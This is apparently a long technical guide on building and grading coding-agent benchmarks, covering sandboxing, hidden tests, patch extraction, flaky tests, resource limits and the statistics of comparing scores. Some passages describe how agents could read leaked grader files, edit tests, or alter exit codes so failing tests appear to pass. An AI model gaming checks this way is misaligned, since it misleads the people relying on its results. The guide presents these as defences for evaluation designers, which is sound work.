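The build needs network access, but the tests should run without it. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* enforces this and also replaces the project folder with a fresh copy of the code before grading, which deletes anything the build installed there. JavaScript projects normally keep their packages inside that folder, in `node_modules`, so the build has to install them elsewhere.

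### Keeping the answers out of reach

A project's version history may include the developer's fix. Epoch AI's SWE-bench set-up deletes all history after the date of the issue. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) replaces the whole history with a single commit. This is harder to get wrong, but it also removes the older commits that a developer might read to find out why a line of code exists. Epoch AI's method is better for tasks that depend on such knowledge.

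Epoch AI also blocks network access, as does ExpertCrowd-SWE. In ExpertCrowd-SWE, the image contains the packages the project needs, and the request begins with a note telling the agent that it is offline. Some projects need a database or a similar service to run their tests. For these projects, the note explains how to start the service. The grader later starts its own copy on a private port, so grading doesn't depend on the state of the agent's copy.

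Working offline is less realistic, since developers look things up all the time. Terminal-Bench leaves the internet open and tells agents not to search for solutions to the specific task. Its maintainers call this surprisingly effective, though they later removed two tasks because solutions to them were public. Blocking the network seems worth the loss of realism for tasks built on active open-source projects, where someone may publish a similar fix at any time.

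The hidden tests and the reference solution also need protection. Vrdoljak and colleagues store them inside the image, in a directory that only the administrator account can read, and run the agent as an ordinary user. With this setup, one wrong permission would expose the files. If grading happens in a separate container, the benchmark author can leave them out of the agent's container. An automatic check for leaked files is still sensible. In a set of computation tasks, Yang and colleagues search the agent's folder for grader files and reference outputs before each run, and cancel the run if they find any.

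### Extracting the patch

When the agent finishes or runs out of time, the harness should stop every process that the agent started and then collect its changes. The obvious command, `git diff`, leaves out new files that nobody has told Git to track. If the agent put its expiry code in a new file, `expiry.py`, the patch would contain the line that imports this file but not the file itself. These commands include it:

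```bash
git add -A
git diff --cached --binary "$BASE_COMMIT" > patch.diff
```

Comparing with the base commit also catches work the agent has already committed, which a plain `git diff` would miss. The `--binary` flag preserves images and other non-text files.

Git still skips any new file on the project's ignore list, which may cover data files as well as rubbish, so the harness should record which ignored files the agent created. The agent's Git settings can also change the patch's format. For example, `diff.noprefix` removes the folder prefixes that `git apply` expects, so a good patch may fail to apply. The harness should extract the patch with its own settings.

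### From patch to verdict in a fresh container

Grading then takes six steps:

1. Start a new container from the pinned image, with the network off.
2. Apply the patch and rebuild any compiled code. Otherwise the tests may run the old version.
3. Restore the original version of every file that the hidden tests will change, and delete anything the agent created where a new test file belongs.
4. Add the hidden tests.
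5. Compare the tests that the test runner finds with the list of expected tests.
6. Run them and save a result for each.

The method for restoring files comes from Yang and colleagues, who add the hidden tests only after the agent's process ends. They grade in the folder where the agent worked, but the same conflicts can occur in a fresh container because the patch includes the agent's test files. If the hidden tests still conflict after the clean-up, Yang and colleagues fail the run. This is cautious, but it could reject a correct solution because of a file name. A benchmark author can avoid most such conflicts by copying in complete test files rather than applying them as a patch, and by putting them in their own folder where the project allows it.

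Restoring the tests also discards legitimate edits. An agent might rename a method and update the existing tests to match, then fail when the grader restores the originals. Epoch AI therefore instructs the model in its prompt not to modify tests. ExpertCrowd-SWE gives the same instruction.

Test settings are harder to protect because they often share a file with things the agent may legitimately change. In many Python projects, `pyproject.toml` holds both the test settings and the dependencies. Restoring the whole file would erase any dependency the agent correctly declared, so it is better for the grader to supply its own test settings and leave the file alone.

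Before running any tests, Yang and colleagues have pytest list the tests it can find. If it finds none, the run fails, because some tools would otherwise report success on an empty test run. This check is necessary, but it doesn't detect when only some of the tests are missing. If the cache task has six hidden tests and pytest finds five, the patch might fail the missing one. The grader should compare the names of the tests found with the names expected, then check after the run that each test produced a result, since a test can also be skipped or crash halfway.

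*HerAgent* describes a project in which pytest tries to run an unfinished template as a test file and stops with a syntax error. Changing the exit code would make the command appear to succeed even though none of the intended tests had run.

The saved report should include each test's name, result, duration and error message, along with the patch, the image digest and the grader version. Anyone can then use it to find out why a run failed, or to grade the same patch again after a repair.

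### When to fail, repeat or repair

A run can fail because the agent's code is wrong or because something around it broke. The report usually indicates which:

| Problem | How it shows | Response |
|---|---|---|
| New file missing from the patch | An import fails, but the file exists in the agent's container | Repair the extraction and grade again |
| Undeclared dependency | The tests pass where the agent worked, but a package is missing in the fresh container | Fail the run, if declaring the package would have worked |
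| Absent test data | "File not found", even for the reference solution | Repair the task |
| Flaky test | The same patch gets different verdicts | Repair the test and regrade every patch |
| Expired package | The image no longer builds, or the reference solution starts to fail | Repair the task |
| Agent exceeds the stated time limit | The run stops at the limit | Fail the run |
| Machine or container breaks down | The report is missing or incomplete | Repeat the run in a new container |

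It is fair to fail a patch that needs an undeclared package, because other users would hit the same error. But an offline grader can't install declared packages either. The benchmark author can tell agents to use only what is already installed, or let the grader install declared packages before it turns off the network.

Storing packages in advance helps only the patches that use those packages. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) mentions a project, Lego-RL, that takes its stored Go packages from the reference solution. A correct patch that uses a different package could then fail, so the reference solution would influence the verdict even if the tests check only behaviour.

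The best way to handle a flaky test is to remove the cause of the flakiness. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a MicroPython test that froze in the containers used by Laguna's developers because one thread never let the others run. The developers replaced a `pass` statement with `time.sleep(0)`, which lets other threads run.

If the cause of a test failure is hard to remove, a narrow exception can work. In one Django task, the regression tests fail even with the reference solution because of a problem in shutting down the test database. The Laguna developers ignore this failure only if it exactly matches the one from the reference solution and nothing else fails. Repeating the tests until they pass would be simpler, but it would give a patch with an intermittent bug several chances to pass.

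Outside dependencies caused enough trouble in Terminal-Bench that the Laguna developers stored copies of them for seven tasks and repaired nine others whose packages had changed. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* attributes the 28 repairs in that version to changed dependencies, tight resource limits, and instructions that didn't match the tests. An author can find broken dependencies early by regularly rerunning the reference solution. *CI-Repair-Bench* (2026) periodically rechecks all its tasks and, when a package or service is no longer available, moves the task to the closest configuration that still works.

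Some benchmark users drop unreliable tasks instead. Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because the other 16 don't work reliably on its machines. Often a test needs the network, or the specified packages are incompatible with the code. Other developers report SWE-bench scores on different subsets, such as 477 tasks for GPT-5. Leaving out Epoch's 16 tasks could shift a score by at most 3.2 percentage points. In practice the effect is much smaller, since agents had solved 11 of the 16 elsewhere, and GPT-5 Mini's score would change by only 0.1 points.

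### Time and memory limits

An agent that runs out of time has failed if everyone knew the limit in advance and the machine worked normally. Yang and colleagues stop each run after 60 minutes and count it as a failure, but exclude environment failures from the calculation.

ExpertCrowd-SWE is more lenient. Vrdoljak and colleagues exclude and repeat runs that broke for technical reasons, which is reasonable, but they do the same for runs that reached the limit on steps or output. This removed 27 runs by Claude Opus 5.5, 55 by Gemini 3.8 Flash and two by Grok 4.6. If Opus's 27 runs had counted as zeros alongside its 500 scored runs, its score would have been roughly 64% instead of 67.3%, about level with GPT-6 Astra, which had no such exclusions. Partial credit for the unfinished work would make the drop smaller, but these exclusions could still account for most of the gap between the top two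 models.

Memory limits are harder to judge. A container has a guaranteed amount of memory and a limit at which the system kills it. If the two are equal, a brief spike can end a run that was going well. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes running one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six settings:

| Limit on resources | Runs lost to infrastructure errors | Effect on the score |
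|---|---|---|
| Exactly the amount specified for the task | 5.8% | Baseline |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | Within noise |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

A generous memory limit changes what the benchmark measures. Raising the limit to as much as three times the specified amount mostly prevented accidental crashes, and most of the runs it saved would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the score rose faster than the errors fell, because the agent could now use methods that need a lot of memory. In one statistics task, some models start by installing a large set of data-science packages, which exhausts a small container's memory before they have written any code. Other models write the mathematics themselves and need far less memory.

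Anthropic recommends setting a container's guaranteed resources separately from the limit at which it is killed, with a gap large enough to absorb spikes but small enough not to change the score. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points. Terminal-Bench used the same approach to set the limits for version 4.0, including an eight-hour limit for every task, and its maintainers report that leading models now rarely or never run out of time.

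### Errors that a clean container leaves in place

Grading in a clean container makes the result repeatable but not necessarily correct. If the tests are weak, an incomplete patch will pass every time. Rejecting it requires better tests, checked with control patches.

Deleting the project's later history from the container and blocking network access do not stop a model from reproducing a fix it memorised during training.

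### When the result isn't a patch

Some tasks don't end in a change to source code. Suppose the request is to move a company's records to a new version of a database without losing any. The grader can't tell from the agent's scripts whether the records survived, so it has to check the database. Anthropic similarly says that a flight-booking agent's success depends on whether a reservation exists in the database, not on the agent's final message.

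Terminal-Bench contains many tasks like this. Its current version, 4.1, has 66 tasks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*. Since version 3.0, the benchmark has used separate containers for the agent and the grader, but what passes between them is often something other than a patch, such as a copy of a database, a compiled program, a trained machine-learning model, or the entire disk of a virtual machine.

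*Verify Harbor tasks in a separate sandbox* (Harbor, 2026) describes how to grade an agent's work in a separate container. The task's author lists the files to copy, and Harbor transfers them to a grading container that can have its own software, memory and network settings. The author can install the test tools there in advance, so grading doesn't depend on a download. The main restriction is that Harbor transfers only files, so running processes and anything held only in memory are lost.

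A database therefore has to be saved to a file first. In an example from Harbor's *Artifact Collection*, the database runs in its own container beside the agent's. Harbor stops the agent's container, runs a command that writes the database's contents to a file, and copies that file. Stopping the agent's container prevents its leftover processes from altering the data while Harbor collects it.

A running web service is harder to grade in a clean container. The benchmark author can query it before the agent's container shuts down and save the replies, but those replies come from a machine that the agent controlled. Alternatively, the task can require a start command, which the grader uses to launch the service in the clean container. This is more trustworthy, but it tests whether the service can start, not whether the agent left it running. If the user needs it running, the author may have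 to grade in the agent's container and accept the risks.

Copying can also fail. If a file doesn't arrive, Harbor doesn't fail the run, but records the problem in a list of everything it tried to collect. A grader that doesn't check this list could give an agent zero because Harbor failed to copy a file.

Terminal-Bench can change its graders without rerunning the agents, because the saved results can be regraded. The first number in its version changes when the tasks or the agent's environment change, and everyone then has to rerun their agents. The second number changes when only the graders do, and regrading is enough. For example, agents that had already attempted version 4.0 needed new verdicts for 4.1 but no new runs.

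## What a score on a small set of tasks can show

Suppose agent A passes 62 of 100 tasks and agent B passes 58 of the same 100. Even if the grader judged every patch correctly, A may not be the better agent. Agents behave differently each time they run, so the order might reverse if both tried the same tasks again. It might also reverse on another 100 tasks of the same kind, because this set may happen to suit A.

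Running the agents again on the same tasks only helps estimate how much their scores vary between runs. Most readers care more about performance on other tasks, since they want to know how an agent will do on their own work.

### Running the same agent again

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores change between reruns. They ran three open models, each with two harnesses and two settings, ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 runs. The gap between the best and worst of the ten scores was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination of model, harness and setting. One model's scores ranged from 28.8% to 32.4% with nothing changed between attempts.

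The settings differed in temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word. At temperature zero a model should always pick the most likely word, but rounding and the way servers group requests still cause small differences. The scores varied about as much as before. In one Django task, two runs at temperature zero began with the same 93 tokens (words or parts of words). The run that continued with "Let me search" put its new method in the wrong place and failed, while the run that continued with "Let me check" solved the task.

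Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier scores, because doing so changes the system the benchmark measures. For example, in Bjarnason and colleagues' study, one model's average score fell from 31.4% to 20.4% at temperature zero.

Averaging several runs is safer. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with typical variation, detecting a true improvement of two points takes about nine full runs per agent, and detecting one point takes 36. Even then, the runs would show only that the improvement is real on those 500 tasks.

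### Drawing different tasks

To draw conclusions about tasks outside a benchmark, Miller treats the benchmark as a random sample from a much larger, imaginary collection of similar tasks. The agent's score on the benchmark is then an estimate of its true score on the whole collection.

Let *p* be the share of the whole collection that the agent would pass. Count a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, so the average is *p*. A pass is 1 − *p* above the average and has probability *p*. A failure is *p* below it and has probability 1 − *p*. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the average, is therefore

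*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*).

Averaging over *N* independent tasks divides the variance by *N*. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the benchmark score and the true score, is the square root of the result:

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*)

If *N* is large, about 95% of samples give a score within 1.96 standard errors of the true one. This distance is the 95% margin. For an agent that scores 50%, it works out as follows:

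| Tasks | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | 9.8 points |
| 500 | 2.2 points | 4.4 points |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 3.1 points |

Halving a score's margin of error takes four times as many tasks. The margin is smaller for scores far from 50%. For example, it is 7.8 points for an agent that scores 80% on 100 tasks.

Benchmark designers don't really choose tasks at random, so the margin of error describes only how much the score would change if similar people chose new tasks in the same way. It doesn't cover other kinds of programming. It also leaves out grading errors, because new tasks would probably have the same ones.

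### Ten tasks

The usual formula for a confidence interval is unreliable when there are very few tasks. If an agent fails all ten tasks, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, which would mean the agent could never solve a task of this kind. If it passes one task, the interval runs from −9% to 29%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) object to Miller's approach for this reason in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. The central limit theorem (CLT) says that averages of many independent values follow a bell curve, and the figure of 1.96 depends on this theorem. Bowyer and colleagues simulated small benchmarks and counted how often the usual 95% interval contained the true score. Even with 100 questions, the interval contained it only 92.5% of the time.

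They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which is easy to calculate. The usual method estimates the standard error from the observed score. The Wilson interval instead includes every true score *p* for which the observed score would lie within 1.96 standard errors, working out the standard error from *p* itself. With *s* for the observed score and *z* = 1.96, its two ends are

(*s* + *z*²/2*N* ± *z*√(*s*(1 − *s*)/*N* + *z*²/4*N*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*N*).

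| Tasks passed | Usual interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 28% |
| 1 of 10 | −9% to 29% | 2% to 40% |
| 4 of 10 | 10% to 70% | 17% to 69% |
| 50 of 100 | 40.2% to 59.8% | 40.4% to 59.6% |
| 95 of 100 | 90.7% to 99.3% | 88.8% to 97.8% |

With 100 tasks and a mid-range score, Miller's formula and the Wilson interval hardly differ, so Miller's formula is good enough. It works less well near 0%, where scores on a new benchmark may start, and near 100%, where they usually end up. The Wilson interval takes no more effort, so it is a sensible choice for any pass rate.

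Real-SWE, the benchmark of private company code, has ten tasks. Specific Labs ran each of eight combinations of model and harness eight times on each task, 640 runs in all. Claude Fable 5.1 came first with 38.8%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 33.8% and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 31.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol came last with 16.2%.

Each of these percentages comes from 80 runs, but runs at the same task tend to agree, so they are worth somewhere between ten and 80 independent results:

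| Model | Score | If all 80 runs were independent | If runs at the same task always agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 38.8% | 29% to 50% | 16% to 68% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.2% | 10% to 26% | 4% to 47% |

Replacing a single task could change a model's score by ten points. If one task that Fable always solves were replaced by one it never solves, Fable would fall to 28.8%, level with GLM 5.3 in fourth place. Real-SWE is decent evidence that none of these models can reliably do this kind of work, but weak evidence about which of them is best.

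### Splitting the variance

Repeated runs do help, though only up to a point. Miller splits the uncertainty into two parts. For *N* tasks with *k* runs each:

SE² = between-task variance/*N* + within-task variance/(*Nk*)

Between-task variance measures how much the agent's average result differs from task to task, and within-task variance measures how much its results differ across runs of the same task. Extra runs of each task reduce only the within-task variance's contribution to the score's uncertainty, while extra tasks reduce both contributions.

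Claude Opus 5.5 scores 67.3% on ExpertCrowd-SWE, with a margin of error of 4.7 points, based on five runs of each of 100 tasks. Its scores vary between runs of the same task, with an average standard deviation of 13.6 points.

1. The standard error is 4.7/1.96 = 2.4 points. Its square is 5.75, and multiplying by 100 tasks gives 575.
2. The within-task variance is about 13.6² = 185. Averaging five runs leaves a fifth of that, or 37.
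3. The between-task variance is therefore about 575 − 37 = 538.

Putting these numbers back into the formula gives the margin for other designs:

| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 5.3 points |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 4.7 points |
| 100 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 4.5 points |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 2.4 points |

The figures are approximate, because squaring an average deviation somewhat understates the average variance. Even so, most of the uncertainty clearly comes from the choice of tasks. Spreading 500 runs over 500 tasks would halve the margin of error, although writing a task costs far more than running one.

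Reruns can help more when tasks are graded pass or fail. One combination tested by Bjarnason and colleagues averaged 34.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. This implies about half of the total variance came from differences between runs of the same task. Unlimited reruns would have cut the margin of error on 500 tasks from roughly four points to three.

### The results of ExpertCrowd-SWE

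Vrdoljak and colleagues report separate margins for other tasks and for reruns:

| Model | Score | Margin, other tasks | Margin, reruns | Tasks with full credit at least once | Tasks with full credit all five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 4.7 | 1.9 | 47 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 5.5 | 1.5 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | 3.7 | 0.4 | 25 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 4.3 | 1.5 | 9 | 1 |
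| Qwen 3.8 Max | 33.5% | 3.3 | 1.4 | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5% | 3.7 | 1.4 | 9 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 32.2% | 3.5 | 1.2 | 4 | 0 |

The margins for other tasks range from 3.3 to 5.5 points, compared with 0.4 to 1.9 for reruns. A leaderboard that printed only the rerun margins would misleadingly show Opus clearly ahead, at 65.4% to 69.2% compared with 62.2% to 65.2% for Astra. With the margins for other tasks, the two intervals overlap a lot.

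The rerun margins are also rough. Vrdoljak and colleagues calculate them from how much the total benchmark score varies across five rounds of runs. Fable's runs vary more within a task than any other model's, with an average deviation of 16.9 points. That would normally produce a rerun margin of about 1.5 points, so Fable's margin of 0.4 points is probably partly luck.

The margins for other tasks are all much smaller than the 9.8 points in the earlier table for 100 tasks, mainly because partial-credit scores such as 0.5 and 0.7 are closer together than 0 and 1. These margins apply to average credit, not to the share of tasks that a model completes.

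### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

Agents tend to find the same tasks hard. When two agents attempt the same set, an unusually hard set lowers both scores and has less effect on the gap between them. A paired comparison takes advantage of this by working with the difference on each task. If *r* is the correlation between the two agents' task scores, the standard error of the gap is

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2*r* × SE_A × SE_B).

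Opus leads Astra by 3.6 points. The two models' scores are correlated across tasks (*r* = 0.42), and accounting for this reduces the margin of error on the gap from 7.2 points to 5.5. Vrdoljak and colleagues estimate the paired interval by repeatedly redrawing the 100 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and it runs from −1.4 to +9.7. The results are therefore compatible with Astra being slightly better or with Opus being nearly ten points better.

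They also run a permutation test. If the two models were equally good, chance would decide which came out ahead on each task. A program randomly flips the sign of each task's difference, averages the results, and repeats this 20,000 times. About 20% of the repeats give an average gap at least as large as the real one, which is too often to rule out chance.

Pairing can also detect a difference when the separate intervals overlap. Fable's interval is 42.8% to 50.2% and Gemini's is 35.7% to 44.3%, but the paired interval for Fable's lead is 1.6 to 10.5 points, which excludes zero.

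If each agent runs once and each task is pass or fail, McNemar's test does the same job. Tasks that both agents pass, or both fail, don't favour either agent, so the test ignores them. If the agents are equally good, each remaining task is like a coin toss. Suppose A and B from the opening example disagree on 20 of the 100 tasks:

| Tasks only A passes | Tasks only B passes | Gap on 100 tasks | Chance of a split at least this uneven |
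|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 | 4 points | 50% |
| 13 | 7 | 6 points | 26% |
| 14 | 6 | 8 points | 12% |
| 15 | 5 | 10 points | 4% |

A's lead of 62 to 58 comes from the 20 tasks that only one agent solved, 12 by A and 8 by B. Two equally good agents would split those tasks at least this unevenly, in either direction, about half the time. A split of 13 to 7 would still be weak evidence of a difference. The split would have to be at least 15 to 5 to be significant at the conventional 5% level.

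Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) point out in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* that two models must disagree on at least six tasks for the gap between them to pass the test, and six is enough only if all of them favour the same model. If the models were equally good, that would happen with six disagreements 3.1% of the time (2 × (1/2)⁶) and with five 6.3% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold. The smallest gap that can pass is therefore six percentage points on 100 tasks and 60 on ten. Repeated runs loosen this limit because they allow a comparison of averages. But even on Real-SWE, with eight runs per task, a simple count of which model did better on each task would need one model to be ahead on at least nine of the ten.

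### How many tasks a comparison needs

Before building a benchmark, its author should decide what gap it has to detect and how reliably. Power is the probability that a test will detect a real gap of a given size, and 80% is a common target. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the standard formula for paired results. If two agents disagree on a share *d* of the tasks and the true gap is *g*, then

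*N* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*d* − *g*²)/*g*².

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 raises the power from 50% to 80%. The difference on one task can be 1, 0 or −1, and its variance is *d* − *g*².

For a gap of five points between agents that disagree on 20% of the tasks, this gives

*N* = 7.85 × (0.20 − 0.0025)/0.0025 ≈ 620 tasks.

Reliably detecting a ten-point gap takes about 150 tasks, and a two-point gap takes about 3,900. A benchmark with 100 tasks can reliably detect a gap of about 12 points, and 500 tasks lower that to about 5.6. Miller finds in a similar example that detecting a three-point gap takes 969 questions, and suggests that new evaluations contain at least 1,000. Hardly any benchmarks with purpose-written tasks have close to that many.

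Partial credit and repeated runs reduce the number of tasks needed. Based on the spread of the differences between Opus and Astra, ExpertCrowd-SWE would need about 250 tasks to detect a five-point gap in average credit.

Kotawala warns about a mistake in calculating how many tasks a comparison needs. Many calculators assume two separate groups and report the size of one. Multiplying that figure by 1 − *r* to allow for pairing gives about half the correct number. For scores of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3, this gives 515 tasks instead of 1,028.

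A significant result doesn't prove that the benchmark was big enough. If the true gap is 1.96 standard errors, the test will miss it about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about twice as many tasks.

### Many comparisons at once

At the 5% level, about one comparison in 20 between equal agents will look significant by chance. Seven equally good models form 21 pairs, so a table comparing them would contain about one false difference on average. Holm's method corrects for this by requiring the smallest of *m* p-values to be below 5%/*m*, the next smallest below 5%/(*m* − 1), and so on until one fails.

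Vrdoljak and colleagues use Holm's method to correct their comparisons with the top model, and Opus stays clearly ahead of every model except Astra. They also place Fable above Gemini, and Gemini above the remaining three, which makes four tiers. The intervals behind these lower boundaries are not corrected, so they are less certain.

Agents are much harder to tell apart on a crowded leaderboard. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares the top 30 submissions to SWE-bench Verified, whose scores span 8.8 points. McNemar's test found a significant difference in 194 of the 435 possible pairs without correction for multiple comparisons, and in 41 with Holm's correction. It found none in the 29 pairs of neighbours on the leaderboard, which typically differed by a single task. On the original SWE-bench, with 2,294 tasks and scores from 0.2% to 52.6%, it found a significant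 difference in 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs.

Liu and colleagues suggest publishing tiers instead of ranks. The top 30 form three tiers without Holm's correction and two with it. Tiers are less misleading than ranks, but two agents in the same tier are not necessarily equal. Srinivasan and Menzies compared 34 runs on a 48-task subset of SWE-bench Verified. After correcting for multiple comparisons, they could not separate 40% of the pairs, including one with a gap of 14.6 points. They could show that two runs were within ten points of each other for only 4.8% of the pairs. For most of the unseparated pairs, 48 tasks are too few to tell whether the runs differ or are nearly equal.

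### Tasks from the same project

The formulas so far treat every task as independent. Tasks from one code base share conventions, tools and difficulty, so an agent that does well on one may do well on the others. With *m* tasks from each project and a correlation of *ρ* between results in the same project, the variance grows by a factor known as the design effect:

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) estimates *ρ* at about 0.037 from public submissions to SWE-bench Verified. Even this small value gives a design effect of 1.7 for 20 tasks from each of two projects. The measured effect was slightly smaller, and the 40 tasks were about as informative as 26 drawn at random from the whole benchmark.

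SWE-bench Verified takes 500 tasks from 12 projects. If each project supplied the same number, the design effect would be about 2.5, and the 500 tasks would predict performance on other Python projects only as precisely as 200 independent tasks. The margin of error for a score of 50% would rise from 4.4 points to 6.9. ExpertCrowd-SWE and DeepSWE avoid nearly all of this loss of precision by using almost as many projects as tasks. But tasks can also share an author. Seventeen engineers wrote ExpertCrowd-SWE's 100 tasks, and if one of them writes unusually strict graders, scores on that engineer's tasks will all tend to be low.

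Miller recommends a standard error that adjusts for such clusters, and found that it could be three times the ordinary one on a reading test with many questions per passage. The adjustment needs a fair number of clusters. When Qiu tried a similar method on 40 tasks from two projects, the 95% intervals contained the true score only 53% of the time. With one project they never did, because results from a single project can't show how much projects differ. Qiu therefore takes *ρ* from earlier results on the same benchmark.

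### Tasks chosen for difficulty

A benchmark's makers may also keep only the tasks that are hard for current models, as Vrdoljak and colleagues did for ExpertCrowd-SWE. They report that the scores of Opus 5.5, Astra, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash span 34.8 points on ExpertCrowd-SWE, but all fall between 71.4% and 72.3% on DeepSWE.

The order of those four models on DeepSWE means very little. According to Epoch AI, each configuration attempts all 113 tasks four times, and the public data include an interval for variation between runs. The margin of error for generalising to other tasks would be around seven points, and only 0.9 points separate the four models.

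The contrast between the two benchmarks doesn't show that ExpertCrowd-SWE is better at ranking models for everyday work. Opus's 67.3% is its average credit on tasks that passed a difficulty filter, and its 4.7-point margin applies to other tasks that would pass the same filter. On ordinary tickets, all seven models would probably score higher and closer together. The benchmarks also use different harnesses and scoring rules, so difficulty may explain only part of the contrast.

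A wider spread of scores doesn't necessarily make a benchmark more informative. Liu and colleagues dropped every SWE-bench Verified task that the top 20 submissions had all passed or all failed. The spread of the top 30 more than doubled, from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but the statistical test still couldn't separate any neighbours in the ranking, because it had already ignored nearly all of the dropped tasks. A benchmark gets better at separating two agents when it adds tasks that only one of them passes, provided it is usually the same one.

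### One attempt or several

Most leaderboards report pass@1, the chance that a single attempt passes. Some also report pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts passes, or pass^*k*, the chance that all *k* do. If an agent passed a task in *c* of *m* recorded runs, the estimates count the possible ways to pick *k* of those runs:

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*)/C(*m*, *k*), and pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*)/C(*m*, *k*)

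C(*m*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *m*. An agent that passes in three of ten runs has a pass@1 of 30%. Its pass@5 is 1 − C(7, 5)/C(10, 5) = 1 − 21/252, or 92%, and its pass^5 is zero, because any five of the ten runs include a failure.

The three measures can differ widely for the same agent. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment, one combination had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. A published score is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, counting only the best of five runs would raise Fable's score from 46.5% to 66.7%, almost the same as Opus's ordinary score.

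Pass@*k* is useful to someone who can recognise the successful attempt. Users don't have the benchmark's hidden tests, so they may have to review five patches to find the good one. Opus earns full credit at least once in five runs on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for Astra, so it suits a user who can check several attempts. Astra earns full credit on all five runs for 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Opus, so someone who wants to run an agent once and trust the result might prefer Astra.

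### Item response models

A plain score gives every task the same weight. Item response models, which psychologists developed for school and aptitude tests, estimate how hard each task is and how able each agent is at the same time. In the simplest one, the Rasch model, an agent with ability *θ* passes a task of difficulty *z* with probability

1/(1 + e^−(*θ* − *z*)).

If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. If ability is one unit higher, it is 73%, and two units higher, 88%.

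Fitting the model requires every agent's result on every task. Stanford AIMS Lab publishes such data for many benchmarks, including 36,289 results from 68 agent configurations on DeepSWE and 67,000 from 134 agents on SWE-bench Verified. The lab fits a Rasch model to 80% of the results and predicts the rest. It measures accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen pass gets a higher predicted probability of passing than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 0.5. The model scores 0.941 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.845 on DeepSWE.

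These numbers mean that agent ability and task difficulty explain much of the pattern of passes and failures, but they don't measure the quality of the benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified includes results from very weak and very strong agents, which makes many of the results easy to predict. DeepSWE's data contain several attempts by the same agent at the same task, and no model of this kind can predict which of those will succeed. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) finds a similar range with a version that gives the language model and the harness separate abilities, reporting 0.939 for SWE-bench Verified, 0.925 for Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 0.870 for SWE-bench Pro.

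Once the difficulties are known, a new agent needn't attempt every task. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, simulated adaptive tests with 166 existing submissions to SWE-bench Verified. After each result, the test updated its estimate of the agent's ability and chose the unused task closest to that estimate in difficulty. Tasks that are far too easy or too hard for the agent provide little information about its ability, so the test can skip them. After 25 tasks, the estimates correlated at 0.98 with those from all 500.

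That correlation covers submissions that solved from 0.4% to 79.2% of the tasks. Two agents near the top are much harder to tell apart. Liu and colleagues fitted a more flexible item response model and found that SWE-bench Verified provides 2.3 times as much information about a middling agent as about one in the top ten. An item response model can't make up for having too few tasks at the right difficulty.

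A new benchmark also has results from too few agents to estimate the difficulty of its tasks well. Bulut cites research in which 30 test takers were too few to estimate difficulties properly, and ExpertCrowd-SWE has results from seven models. ExpertCrowd-SWE could publish every result by task now and leave estimating difficulty until many more agents have attempted the tasks. Paired comparisons can be made in the meantime because they need only two agents.

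## What a benchmark costs to build and run

A benchmark's makers pay once for authoring, review, environments and trial runs. They pay for evaluation runs each time they test a new model, and for upkeep as long as anyone uses the benchmark. When engineers write the tasks by hand, their time usually costs far more than the model calls.

### Building the tasks

The maintainers who created FrontierCode spent more than 40 hours on each task. The 150 tasks therefore took over 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person. Lu and colleagues report that each task author also had to write four solutions aimed at different scores, try to pass with a deliberately bad solution, and check that a valid alternative passed. An experienced contributor reviewed the task over several rounds before a researcher gave it a final review. Researchers also solved a random subset of the tasks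 themselves.

Starting from an existing fix saves only some of the work, because the fix often needs revising. Cognition reports that in 80% of FrontierCode 2.0's tasks, the reference solution differs from the original project's pull request, up from 60% in the first version. Its audits often found edge cases that the original fix had missed.

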